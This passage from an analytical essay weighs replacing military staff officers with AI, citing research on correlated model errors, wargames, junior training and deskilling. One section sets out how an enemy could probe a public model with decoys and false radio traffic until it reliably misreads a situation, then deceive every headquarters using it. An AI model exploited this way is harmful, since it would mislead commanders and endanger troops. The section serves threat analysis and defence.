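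Asking the model again helps only if its misses are random. If they were, and each attempt caught 60 per cent of flaws, three attempts would catch 94 per cent (1 − 0.4³). But the model may miss the same flaws every time. For example, it may never check whether empty trucks can get back over a one-way bridge. If all its misses are of this kind, three attempts will still catch only 60 per cent.

But the model does better if the commander seldom listens. If an officer who notices a flaw gets a proper hearing only 30 per cent of the time, each officer has a 9 per cent chance of both noticing it and getting that hearing. The eight together then catch the flaw 53 per cent of the time (1 − 0.91⁸).

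| Who looks for the flaw | How often the commander listens | Flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| Eight officers | Always | 94% |
| Eight officers | 30% of the time to each | 53% |
| One model with a fixed blind spot | Always | 60% |
| One model with a fixed blind spot | 80% of the time | 48% |

If the commander always heeds the model, the officers do better than the model when he heeds each of them more than about 36 per cent of the time. If he dismisses one in five of the model's warnings, the officers do better even when he heeds each of them 30 per cent of the time.

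None of these rates is known for a real staff. The studies of airline crews and nurses give some idea how often people speak up, but not how often staff officers notice flaws or how much their blind spots overlap. Researchers know far more about how much models' mistakes overlap.

### How alike models' mistakes are

It is realistic to assume that a model's blind spot stays fixed when it is asked again. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a test of 28 models that answered each question three times, with a setting that makes their answers vary. The correlation between a model's errors on repeated attempts had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and taking the majority of the three answers barely improved results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for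 rough numerical estimates, which are closer to a staff's work. Thirty estimates from one small model were worth about 1.1 independent estimates, and using different small models raised that only to about 1.65.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared different models on a much larger scale. The study used the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to about 14,000, and had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. Among the 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 13 per cent.

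Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer would attract many people too. The 60 per cent is not a value of r, so it cannot go into the formula above.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. They adjusted for the agreement that occurs simply because two accurate models are both right. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. An army that waits for better models should therefore expect fewer errors, but a larger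 share of them may be errors that every good model makes.

Three papers report correlations that do fit the formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models, including some of the strongest of summer 2026, to pick the better of two answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, collected three older models' forecasts for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known.

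| Source | Models | Correlation between errors | What they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The middle row is the best guide to current models. Each of its three models was right on 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The models come from three competing companies, so buying from several suppliers does not by itself provide independent opinions.

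Spiro's 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models' reasoning was. He measures an error as the forecast minus what happened, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if they reasoned differently. Spiro's models came from the same three companies as the models that scored the CSIS staff designs, which is another reason to count those matching scores as little more than one opinion.

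Unanimous models can also be wrong far more often than a commander might expect. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have produced less than one such case. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for the independent judges.

The correlation between pairs of models does not show how often all of them fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that two groups of models can have the same accuracies and pairwise correlations but different rates of total failure. The paper also reports a test of 67 models on 330 maths problems. Every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent, about 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. The count is small, and some of the 17 may have had faulty answer keys, which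 would make every model look wrong. Newer models have probably solved some of the others. But the proof does not depend on which models are tested, and it would also apply to officers. An army would have to count how often everyone misses the same flaw, because it could not calculate this from how often any two people do.

Most of these tests have fixed answers, but a staff also has to come up with plans. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, argues that different models also give very similar responses to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters.

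Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the example and did not find the two clusters. They also object to the original work's comparison of responses to one prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, because any two answers to the same question will have a lot in common. They found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

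A lack of variety is only part of the problem for a staff. If every plan relies on the same count of bridge sections, as in the CSIS Relational Staff, and that count is wrong, better prompts would not correct it.

### Models and people in wargames

Wargames are closer to staff work than multiple-choice questions are. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes one that human experts and language models each played. In its 2026 scenario, a US carrier strike group meets a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Players had to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order of priority. Over two moves, they recommended a response and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon.

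According to the summary in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), the models differed from the experts in their strategic tendencies and in how much aggression they treated as appropriate. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so today's may lean differently. The designers also built the game to have no best action, so a difference from the experts is not necessarily an error.

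The difference still matters to a commander, because officers who disagree about escalation will say so, whereas eight agents running the same model would tend to lean the same way. The agents might still give different answers, since the same model can respond to one crisis in several ways. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency* sets out to measure this variation. But random variation around a single tendency is a poor substitute for separate judgements, as the example of thirty estimates worth 1.1 independent ones shows.

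Newer games have mostly not compared models with human staffs, the comparison a staff planner would want. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, playing against each other and against copies of themselves, with no human players. To learn what a staff would lose by replacing people with a model, researchers would have to give several human staffs and several current models the same crisis, including some factual questions with clearly right or wrong answers.

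### Whether officers make the same mistakes too

Defenders of AI staffs can reasonably reply that officers' errors correlate too, because officers on the same staff went to the same schools, read the same doctrine and know what their commander hopes to hear. If eight officers provide only as much information as one and a half independent estimates, replacing them with a model loses little. No published study appears to have measured this correlation on a military staff, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of work.

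Decades ago, software engineers proposed making critical programs safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the majority of versions decide. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Lecture notes from the University of Washington summarise the answer as "probably not", because people working separately often made similar errors.

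People who check a document for faults also find many of the same ones. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, planted faults in a description of what a program should do and gave it to nine separate teams. Evaluators could do the same with a draft plan. *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) reports figures from Kantorowitz's study of the same method, in which one team of three found 35 per cent of the defects and nine teams together found up to 78 per cent. If the teams' findings had been independent, nine teams would have found 98 per cent.

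The nine teams therefore did about as well as three and a half independent ones. They were students on the same course who used the same inspection method, and many staff officers have similarly shared training and methods. If the eight officers in the earlier example overlapped to the same degree, they would catch about 67 per cent of flaws instead of 94, only slightly more than the model's 60 per cent.

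Professional economists' forecasts look even more alike. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied a US survey of forecasters that has run since 1968. Averaging many forecasts reduced the squared error only to about 80 per cent of a single forecaster's for growth, and to about 60 per cent for inflation. These limits correspond to r in the formula above. Averaging five to ten forecasters achieved nearly all of the reduction.

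Other sources put the human figure much lower.

| People | Task | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|
| Economists (Diebold and colleagues) | Forecasting growth | About 0.8 |
| Economists (Diebold and colleagues) | Forecasting inflation | About 0.6 |
| Crowd members, from earlier research that Spiro cites | Forecasting and similar estimates | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Annotators (Kohli) | Judging sentences | About 0.1 to 0.2 |

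The last row comes from Kohli's estimate that ten human labels are worth four to six independent ones, roughly twice what his nine models were worth. The estimate is biased in favor of people, because his test counted the answer most human annotators chose as correct. He also drew the ten labels at random from the totals, so he did not track the errors of particular individuals.

The economists' figures are high partly because nobody can foresee a pandemic or an oil shock, so all the forecasters miss it together. A division's staff faces the same problem when it predicts what the enemy will do, and adding officers or models will not remove it. The problem doesn't apply to the state of the fuel trucks, which anyone can check by visiting the workshop. A captain who went there makes different errors from a planner who read the database.

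On this evidence, copies of one model are more alike than any human group in the table, while different leading models, at 0.56, fall within the human range. Officers probably have the advantage mainly where they gather their own information. If a staff's captains all read the same screen and guess what the general wants, the staff could lose most of that advantage even without AI.

### Different models and different data

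Rewording the question does little to make models' errors more independent. Kohli changed the instructions, reversed the order of the options and increased the randomness of the answers, but his nine models were still worth about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Mixing models works better, especially if they differ in ability. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of much smaller ones that anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were wrong more often, and the majority of all eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second, harder set of pairs, the mixed group did best.

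Research on forecasting supports this. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that the best combinations used accurate models that made different errors, and that Grok 4 helped more than most for this reason. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) adds that even a poor forecaster can be useful if its biases are distinctive, but warns that a more diverse group is not necessarily more accurate. Chen, however, found that on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the best single one, because it was hard to tell in advance which model to trust on a given question.

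A staff could get more from a second model by using its disagreements to flag items for an officer to check than by counting its answers as votes. In Kohli's test, the majority answer was right 91 per cent of the time when all nine models agreed but only 63 per cent when at least one dissented. However, at least one model dissented on two thirds of the items, so a small staff could not investigate every flagged item.

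Agents can also work from different data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes research in which each agent received its own share of the evidence. This prevented herding and led the agents to revise their views more than when they all saw the same material. For the river crossing, one agent might use the supply database and another the workshops' repair reports. If the first counts ten usable bridge sections and the second counts six, someone can inspect the sections in person.

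This remedy depends on having a second source. Somebody has to ask the workshop, notice that its report contradicts the database and decide which to believe. On many staffs that person is a junior officer, so an army could not both rely on this remedy and cut everyone who collects the information.

### Assigned critics

Another remedy is to have one agent look for flaws in the plan, but this works badly if the critic is the same model as the planner. The survey of forecasting agents reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of identical ones.

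A critic from the same family can also be too lenient. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and the markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51.

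Groups of human critics may catch more errors by using different methods than by having different backgrounds. *Improving Software Reliability* describes an experiment in which 23 students from various majors looked for faults in software documents. Some worked through a checklist, while others built a working model of the system and ran it to see what went wrong. Teams that mixed the two methods missed fewer faults, but mixing majors did not significantly improve results.

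The experiment was small, and two students with different majors have far more in common than a doctor and an artillery officer with ten years' service each. Still, it suggests that a staff should not give every section the same checklist. The G-4 could check the totals while the engineer reviews the crossing plan hour by hour.

Each staff section already looks for problems in its own field. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* describes an experiment on a similar idea, in which each member of a three-person team looks for a different class of fault. Results for methods of this kind have varied. *Improving Software Reliability* cites one experiment in which reviewers who read from an assigned perspective found 51.5 per cent of defects, compared with 36.5 per cent for those with a checklist. In another experiment it cites, reviewers who read from an assigned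 perspective found only 37 per cent.

### Human estimates first

Officers who write their own estimates before they see the model's avoid anchoring on it, and their errors stay independent of the model's. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) provides some evidence that people and models have different weaknesses. It compared human raters with 18 models on short questions that most people can answer. Across 19 types of question, those that people found hardest tended to be easier for the models (a correlation of −0.64). The people and the models did not answer exactly the same questions, and none of the questions was about military planning.

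Suppose the army in the flaw-catching example keeps the model, which catches 60 per cent of flaws, and two of the eight officers, who each notice 30 per cent, independently of the model and of each other. Together, the model and the two officers catch 80 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the officers read the model's answer first, and this halves each officer's chance of noticing a flaw the model missed, the rate falls to 71 per cent.

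Both figures are higher than the 67 per cent for eight officers who overlap as much as the inspection teams did. A small staff with AI could therefore catch more flaws than a large one without it, if the officers who stay can still make their own estimates. The result depends on invented rates and assumes the two officers know enough to notice flaws in every field. If neither knows anything about bridging, for example, they add nothing on that subject.

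Spiro looked for signs that people had already begun to copy models. He took 179 questions that were open on a public forecasting site both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what models would later predict, but only as much as one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. The forecasters were also skilled and had plenty of time, whereas a tired staff with an order due in an hour is more likely to behave like the War College team that built on Donovan's plan.

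### When every headquarters has the same fault

So far the examples have concerned one staff. If many headquarters use the same model, their mistakes become correlated with one another as well.

Suppose ten divisions each face an enemy deception with a 10 per cent chance of success. If the ten staffs judge independently, the enemy fools one of them on average, and the chance of fooling five or more is about 0.2 per cent. If all ten rely on one model that makes the same errors everywhere, the deception has a 10 per cent chance of fooling all ten and otherwise fools none. The average is still one division, but an army that can usually recover from one division's mistake may not recover if all ten make it at once.

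An enemy could cause an error deliberately instead of relying on the 10 per cent chance that one occurs. Many models are on sale or free to download, so its engineers could obtain one and test thousands of arrangements of decoys and false radio traffic until they found an arrangement that the model reliably misread. They could not practise on a particular intelligence officer in this way. Even if the army's model were secret, a public one might be similar enough to practise on, because leading models make so many of the same errors.

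Suppose the enemy discovers that the model underestimates a force when most reports of it are more than a day old. It could move its reserves into place early and keep them hidden until most reports of them were that old. Each division's intelligence agent would estimate that the far bank was weakly held. If the corps used the same model to review the divisions' plans, the review would probably repeat the error and add to everyone's confidence.

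Giving each division a different model would reduce this risk but not remove it. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar arrangement in hiring, in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the gap is error. But if the models ranked a suitable applicant too low for a shared reason, applying to more firms would have done little to help.

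Human armies have shared faults too. The US Army publishes its doctrine, so an enemy can study how its staffs are likely to think. Developers who find a fault in a shared model can correct it everywhere within days, while retraining thousands of officers in new doctrine takes years. But a bad update can also put a new fault into every headquarters on the same day. An army could limit that danger by updating its divisions before its corps, so that the two levels briefly run different versions and can compare results.

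Corps headquarters would also be a sensible place to keep some independent judgement. The corps could check each division's plan with a different model from the one the division used, and with an intelligence officer who had written an estimate from other sources before reading the division's. An enemy would then have to deceive both models and the officer.

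## How junior staff posts train later commanders and planners

The officers best able to check a model's estimate are mostly majors and lieutenant colonels who learned to write estimates as captains. Richards and Arrington want smaller staffs with more expertise per officer. They would concentrate the cuts in work such as combining intelligence and maintaining running estimates, but many officers gain their expertise by doing that work. An army that gives this work to AI and cuts the captains' posts will have to train its later planners some other way.

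### From captain to chief of staff

An infantry officer who ends up as chief of staff of a US division typically follows a path like this one.

| Years of service | Rank | Typical posts | Main school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Lieutenant | Leads a platoon of about 40 soldiers | Basic officer course |
| 4–10 | Captain | Plans on a battalion or brigade staff, commands a company, often returns to a staff | Captains' career course, about five months |
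| 10–16 | Major | Plans for a division, then runs a battalion's operations or its staff | Staff college, about ten months |
| 16–22 | Lieutenant colonel | Commands a battalion, heads a division staff section | |
| 22 onwards | Colonel | Commands a brigade, serves as division chief of staff | War college, about ten months |

The order of staff and command posts varies. The Department of the Army's *Officer Professional Development and Career Management* (2019) describes possible careers but does not prescribe a path that guarantees success. According to Honest MOS, an unofficial careers site, the promotion board considers infantry captains for major after nine or ten years and gives great weight to how well they commanded a company. Staff work fills much of the remaining time. Of three captains who described for the Modern War Institute at West Point how their brigade used AI, two were on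 the staff while waiting to command a company and the third had already commanded two companies.

### What an officer learns by writing estimates

A school can teach the seven steps of the planning process and the formula for fuel consumption, but in a classroom exercise the instructor usually supplies the number of working trucks. The logistics captain in the earlier example had to get that number from the workshop. After the crossing, she will also learn how much fuel the division used and which of her assumptions were wrong. After a few such estimates, she will know which battalion overstates its readiness and whom to call about it.

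A junior staff officer also learns what a commander is likely to ask. This matters because AI models, as MA-Bench showed, most often miss the judgements that no document states. An officer who has never had to make those judgements will struggle to notice when a model has left them out.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make a similar argument about commanders in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They argue that *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for the ability to grasp a whole situation quickly, develops through practice, and that AI is eroding that practice. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much of a good commander's judgement comes from writing estimates and how much from leading troops or getting older.

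The US Army between the world wars is a partial counterexample. It had few large units to practise with, and the historian Peter Schifferle argues that its schools at Fort Leavenworth prepared many of the officers who ran its divisions and corps in the Second World War. But those schools made students solve many map problems and write the orders themselves. A classroom may be able to replace a staff post, but probably only if students do the estimating themselves rather than just learn how it works.

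The training officers get in junior posts is also uneven. As Scott warned, many battalion planners learn from officers who have seldom led the planning process themselves, and a captain on a staff that always skips the war game will not learn to run one.

### Why an army cannot hire experienced planners

An army that trains too few junior staff officers has almost no outside source of senior ones, unlike a company that can hire experienced accountants from its competitors. No civilian employer plans river crossings under fire. Some civilian experience does transfer, particularly in communications and supply, and armies commission doctors and lawyers directly. In June 2025 the US Army also made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, but it wanted them to advise on technology rather than plan combat operations.

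Retired officers, reservists and officers on exchange from allies can fill some gaps. But most of them also learned the work in junior staff posts, so using them only postpones the shortage. Allies may be cutting the same posts too.

The US Army cannot easily keep a reserve of experienced captains either, because its "up or out" system generally forces officers to leave if they repeatedly miss promotion. POGO's *Personnel Reform and Military Effectiveness* criticises the 1980 law behind that system. Changing the law would let the Army keep a good planner who is a poor candidate for command, and would probably be one of the cheaper ways to protect expertise in a smaller staff.

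### How the shortage builds

The number of senior planners an army can produce depends on how many juniors it trains and how many of them turn out to be good at the work:

new senior planners a year = juniors trained a year × share who prove suitable

Suppose the army needs ten new senior planners a year and 40 per cent of juniors prove suitable. It then has to train 25 juniors a year (10 / 0.4). If each spends one year in a junior post, the army needs 25 such posts.

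| Policy | Juniors trained a year | Share suitable | Suitable senior planners a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts kept | 25 | 40% | 10 |
| Half the posts cut | 12.5 | 40% | 5 |
| Half the posts cut, better training | 12.5 | 60% | 7.5 |
| All posts kept, but juniors learn less because AI drafts | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |

With half the posts, the army could still fill all ten senior jobs by promoting 80 per cent of its juniors, but five of the ten would be officers it would previously have rejected. The last row shows that an army can also run short of suitable officers without cutting any posts. If the captains keep their posts but only pass on what an AI has written, and the suitable share drops from 40 to 30 per cent, the effect is the same as cutting a quarter of the posts.

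The shortage takes years to appear because the officers already in the system keep moving up. Suppose an army gets ten new senior planners a year, each ten years after starting in a junior post, and each serves for three years, so it has 30 at a time. It halves the junior posts in 2027 and saves the money immediately. The effect on senior planners can't be seen until 2037, long after the officials who made the cut have moved on. That year the army gets only five new senior planners, and by 2039 it has 15 in total instead of 30. Even if it restores the junior posts in 2037, the first full group won't arrive until 2047, by which time it will have produced 50 fewer senior planners than it would have without the cut.

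An army might accept this risk because it expects AI to do the senior planners' work by 2037 too. The models are improving so quickly that this is a serious possibility, and it would make the missing captains much less important. But if the army cuts posts it turns out to need, it will take a decade to replace the officers those posts would have trained, whereas keeping 12 or 13 unneeded posts only wastes some salaries until the army cuts the posts later.

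AI could also raise or lower the number of senior planners an army needs. Better tools might let one major do the work of two, but the extra checking might require more majors.

### Surgeons, colonoscopies and students

No published trial has followed staff officers who learned their jobs using AI, so the best evidence on learning comes from other professions. In *Shadow Learning*, Beane (2018) studied how surgeons train when a robot changes the work. He observed traditional and robotic surgery at five sites for two years and interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals.

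In traditional surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees help and gradually take over more of the operation. A surgeon controlling a robot needs much less help. Beane told UC Santa Barbara, where he taught, that the trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice". Some still became skilled, but largely by breaking with accepted practice, such as operating with less supervision than the rules required. In an article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, Beane argues that intelligent machines in many industries move trainees away from opportunities to learn and experts away from the hands-on work.

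The robots in his study were not AI, and surgery depends far more on the hands than staff work does. But the trainees lost their practice for a reason that also applies to staff work. The expert no longer needed their help, even though nobody had decided to stop teaching them. A major who can get a draft from an AI in a minute has less reason to assign it to a captain, wait until evening and then explain what is wrong with it.

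Two studies of colonoscopy examined whether doctors lose an existing skill when they use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

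Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the 795 patients before the change differed from the 648 after it, for example in the share of women. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they knew about but did not report how long doctors spent looking, even though this strongly affects what they find.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

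| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. They kept almost none of this gain afterwards, once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors. The unadjusted results overstate the lasting gain because the doctors with higher detection rates did most of the final examinations. AI had neither taught the doctors to find more polyps nor made them noticeably worse at finding them. The trial was small, however, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase.

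Even the "less experienced" doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so they resemble a captain who wrote estimates for two years before the AI arrived. Neither study included anyone who had learned with AI from the first day, as nearly every future captain will. Spotting a polyp is also a narrow visual task that a doctor repeats hundreds of times, whereas a captain may write only a few full estimates a year and get slower, vaguer feedback.

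Experiments with language models are more relevant to this problem because they test people who are learning something new. In late 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school students practise maths without AI, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but not answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without AI, its users scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without AI. The tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not significantly lower exam scores.

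Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect among adults in an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks using an unfamiliar software library. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

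Both experiments measured learning over short periods and used models that are now old. The students learned less because the chatbot did the thinking, so newer models that make fewer mistakes would not obviously help. The results suggest that how a staff captain uses AI matters more than whether she uses it. She probably learns little if the AI writes her fuel estimate, but she might learn a lot if it prompts her to work out how the empty trucks will get back over the bridge.

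### Junior hiring in companies

Companies may already be cutting junior jobs that AI can do, as armies are considering. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in other jobs. Their employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers in the most exposed jobs show no comparable gap.

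The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is largest in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that employment of young workers has fallen in jobs that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach, while employment of experienced workers has grown faster in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice.

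Economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who work for Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that a focus on AI is too narrow. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) summarises their alternative explanation, that US interest rates rose by more than five percentage points from March 2022 and newcomers usually suffer most when hiring slows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But they accept that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that it had partly opened before ChatGPT, and that their data do not establish a cause.

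Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern in public data. In one source, young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 per cent relative to the comparison groups. In another, it fell by about 12 per cent, but only 2 per cent when they weighted the data differently. They also found falls of 15 to 18 per cent around the 2001 and 2008 recessions, long before generative AI, so causes other than AI can produce the same pattern. They cite Danish research that found no decline linked to companies' adoption of AI, and a study in which companies that adopted Copilot hired more junior software engineers.

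These studies measure the number of jobs rather than skills, so they provide little evidence on whether the remaining juniors learn less. They are more useful as a warning about incentives. A company that cuts junior jobs can hope to hire the senior staff it will need in ten years from another company that trained them. An army that did the same would have no such market to hire from. It could also make these cuts quietly, by leaving captains' posts vacant one at a time without ever deciding to abolish them.

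### What officers and military teachers argue

Several military writers fear that officers who rely on AI will get worse at thinking for themselves. An essay on The Cove predicts that the main danger will be intellectual atrophy, as officers' skill shifts "from thinking to supervising outputs". Canter, who wants to automate much of the Pentagon's office work, warns that too much automation would weaken the workforce's critical thinking. The Modern War Institute's *Warfare at the Speed of Thought* proposes restricting AI in military education so that leaders can still work through a problem when AI is unavailable.

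The best reply to concerns about lost training is that captains spend much of their time on work that teaches them very little, such as moving text between slides. SCSP, a Washington think tank, studied 131 US Army officer specialties and estimates in *How AI Will Transform the Army Workforce* that existing AI tools could heavily affect up to 64 per cent of the daily workload in some of them. That is the highest figure, and the affected work would not necessarily be replaced, but it suggests that there is plenty of routine work to remove.

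Three captains writing for the Modern War Institute describe how their brigade used AI to draft orders at a training centre in Louisiana. The brigade's lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. The brigade produced three full orders in about 23 hours each, and the captains say the staff used the time saved to understand the problem. The officers still developed the courses of action by hand. The brigade's executive officer also had AI generate awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

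This is a good way to train captains as well as to plan. But the captains who describe it helped introduce the tools, do not name the AI models they used, and had no comparison group. The AI also inverted phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate movement), invented control measures, and miscalculated travel times by thirty to sixty minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors, presumably because they had worked out such things themselves many times. Officers who use the tool from the start of their careers may find such errors harder to catch.

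It is also difficult to separate formatting from the work that teaches junior staff. One of the brigade's tools read the division's order and listed its tasks, including those the order only implied. That saves hours of tedious reading, but junior planners need to practise the judgement involved in finding implied tasks, such as controlling traffic on the near bank when the order says to "seize the far bank".

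The captains want military schools to teach officers how to check AI output, but such courses may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which a model's bad advice still misled doctors trained in AI. A doctor or officer can know that models make mistakes without knowing enough medicine or logistics to recognise one.

### Practice with AI and time with troops

Simulation could give officers more practice than a staff post does. A captain on a real staff may help plan a handful of major operations in two years, while a simulator could give her one a week and let her try a bad plan without risking lives. The US Army's staff college has started to experiment with this. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes an exercise in which a language model played the headquarters above the students' own. The Army's *US Army Command and General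 Staff College leads AI integration* reports that an AI agent let students play more turns of a wargame, exposed blind spots in their plans and deepened their understanding of doctrine. But this is the college's own assessment, and it includes no test of what the students could do afterwards.

The Turkish experiment suggests that simulation works best when the AI sets the problem and criticises the answer but leaves the estimate to the student. Even then, the student learns war as the simulator models it. If the simulator counts every truck in the database as working, she will learn to assume the same. Simulator training also takes time, so an army that abolishes a captain's staff post and then sends her to a simulator for a year saves no personnel.

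Others argue that officers will learn more if the army sends them back to troop units, and they will learn some things better there. A captain who spends an extra year commanding a transport company learns how often trucks break down and how their crews hide it, which would make her a better judge of any estimate. But she won't learn how fuel, artillery and bridging compete for the same road, because a company commander sees only a small part of the plan. Longer command tours would also give fewer captains the chance to command, unless the army had more companies.

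Storr's proposal to give majors and captains more responsibility on smaller staffs might do better. A captain who briefs the general and has to defend her figures may learn more in one year than in three preparing slides for a colonel. An army could then manage with fewer junior posts, provided that a large enough share of the officers who held them became suitable for later command and planning posts. With half the posts, that share would have to double from 40 to 80 per cent, which is a lot to expect from better jobs alone. With 20 posts instead of 25, it would only have to rise to 50 per cent.

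An army could find out in less than ten years whether its captains are learning. Following the design of the Norwegian trial, it could have captains write an estimate without AI before their staff adopts it, after a year of using it, and again a year later. To include people who had never worked without AI, it would also have to test each new group of captains and compare them with earlier groups at the same stage. If the unaided estimates got worse, the army would know while it still had enough experienced majors to teach the next group.

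## Running a small headquarters when links, power or models are lost

A captain's ability to write an estimate unaided matters most when the AI stops working. A staff that relies on AI needs power, computers, a network, current data and a model it is allowed to use, all at the same time. If each of the five works 95 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all five work only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). A larger staff without AI also needs power and a network, but it can carry on for longer with voice radio, a map and the people in the room.

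| What the staff needs | How it can fail | What stops first | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Fuel runs out, or heat or a strike disables a generator | Servers and satellite terminals, then laptops | Paper maps, battery-powered radios |
| Computing | Machines overheat, or the enemy hits a data centre | Whatever ran on the lost machines | Programs on other machines |
| Network | Jamming, a satellite outage, a cut cable | Reports from other units, and any model in a distant data centre | Programs and data stored in the vehicles |
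| Current data | Hackers or decoys supply false data, or reports stop arriving | Nothing visible | All the software, with wrong answers |
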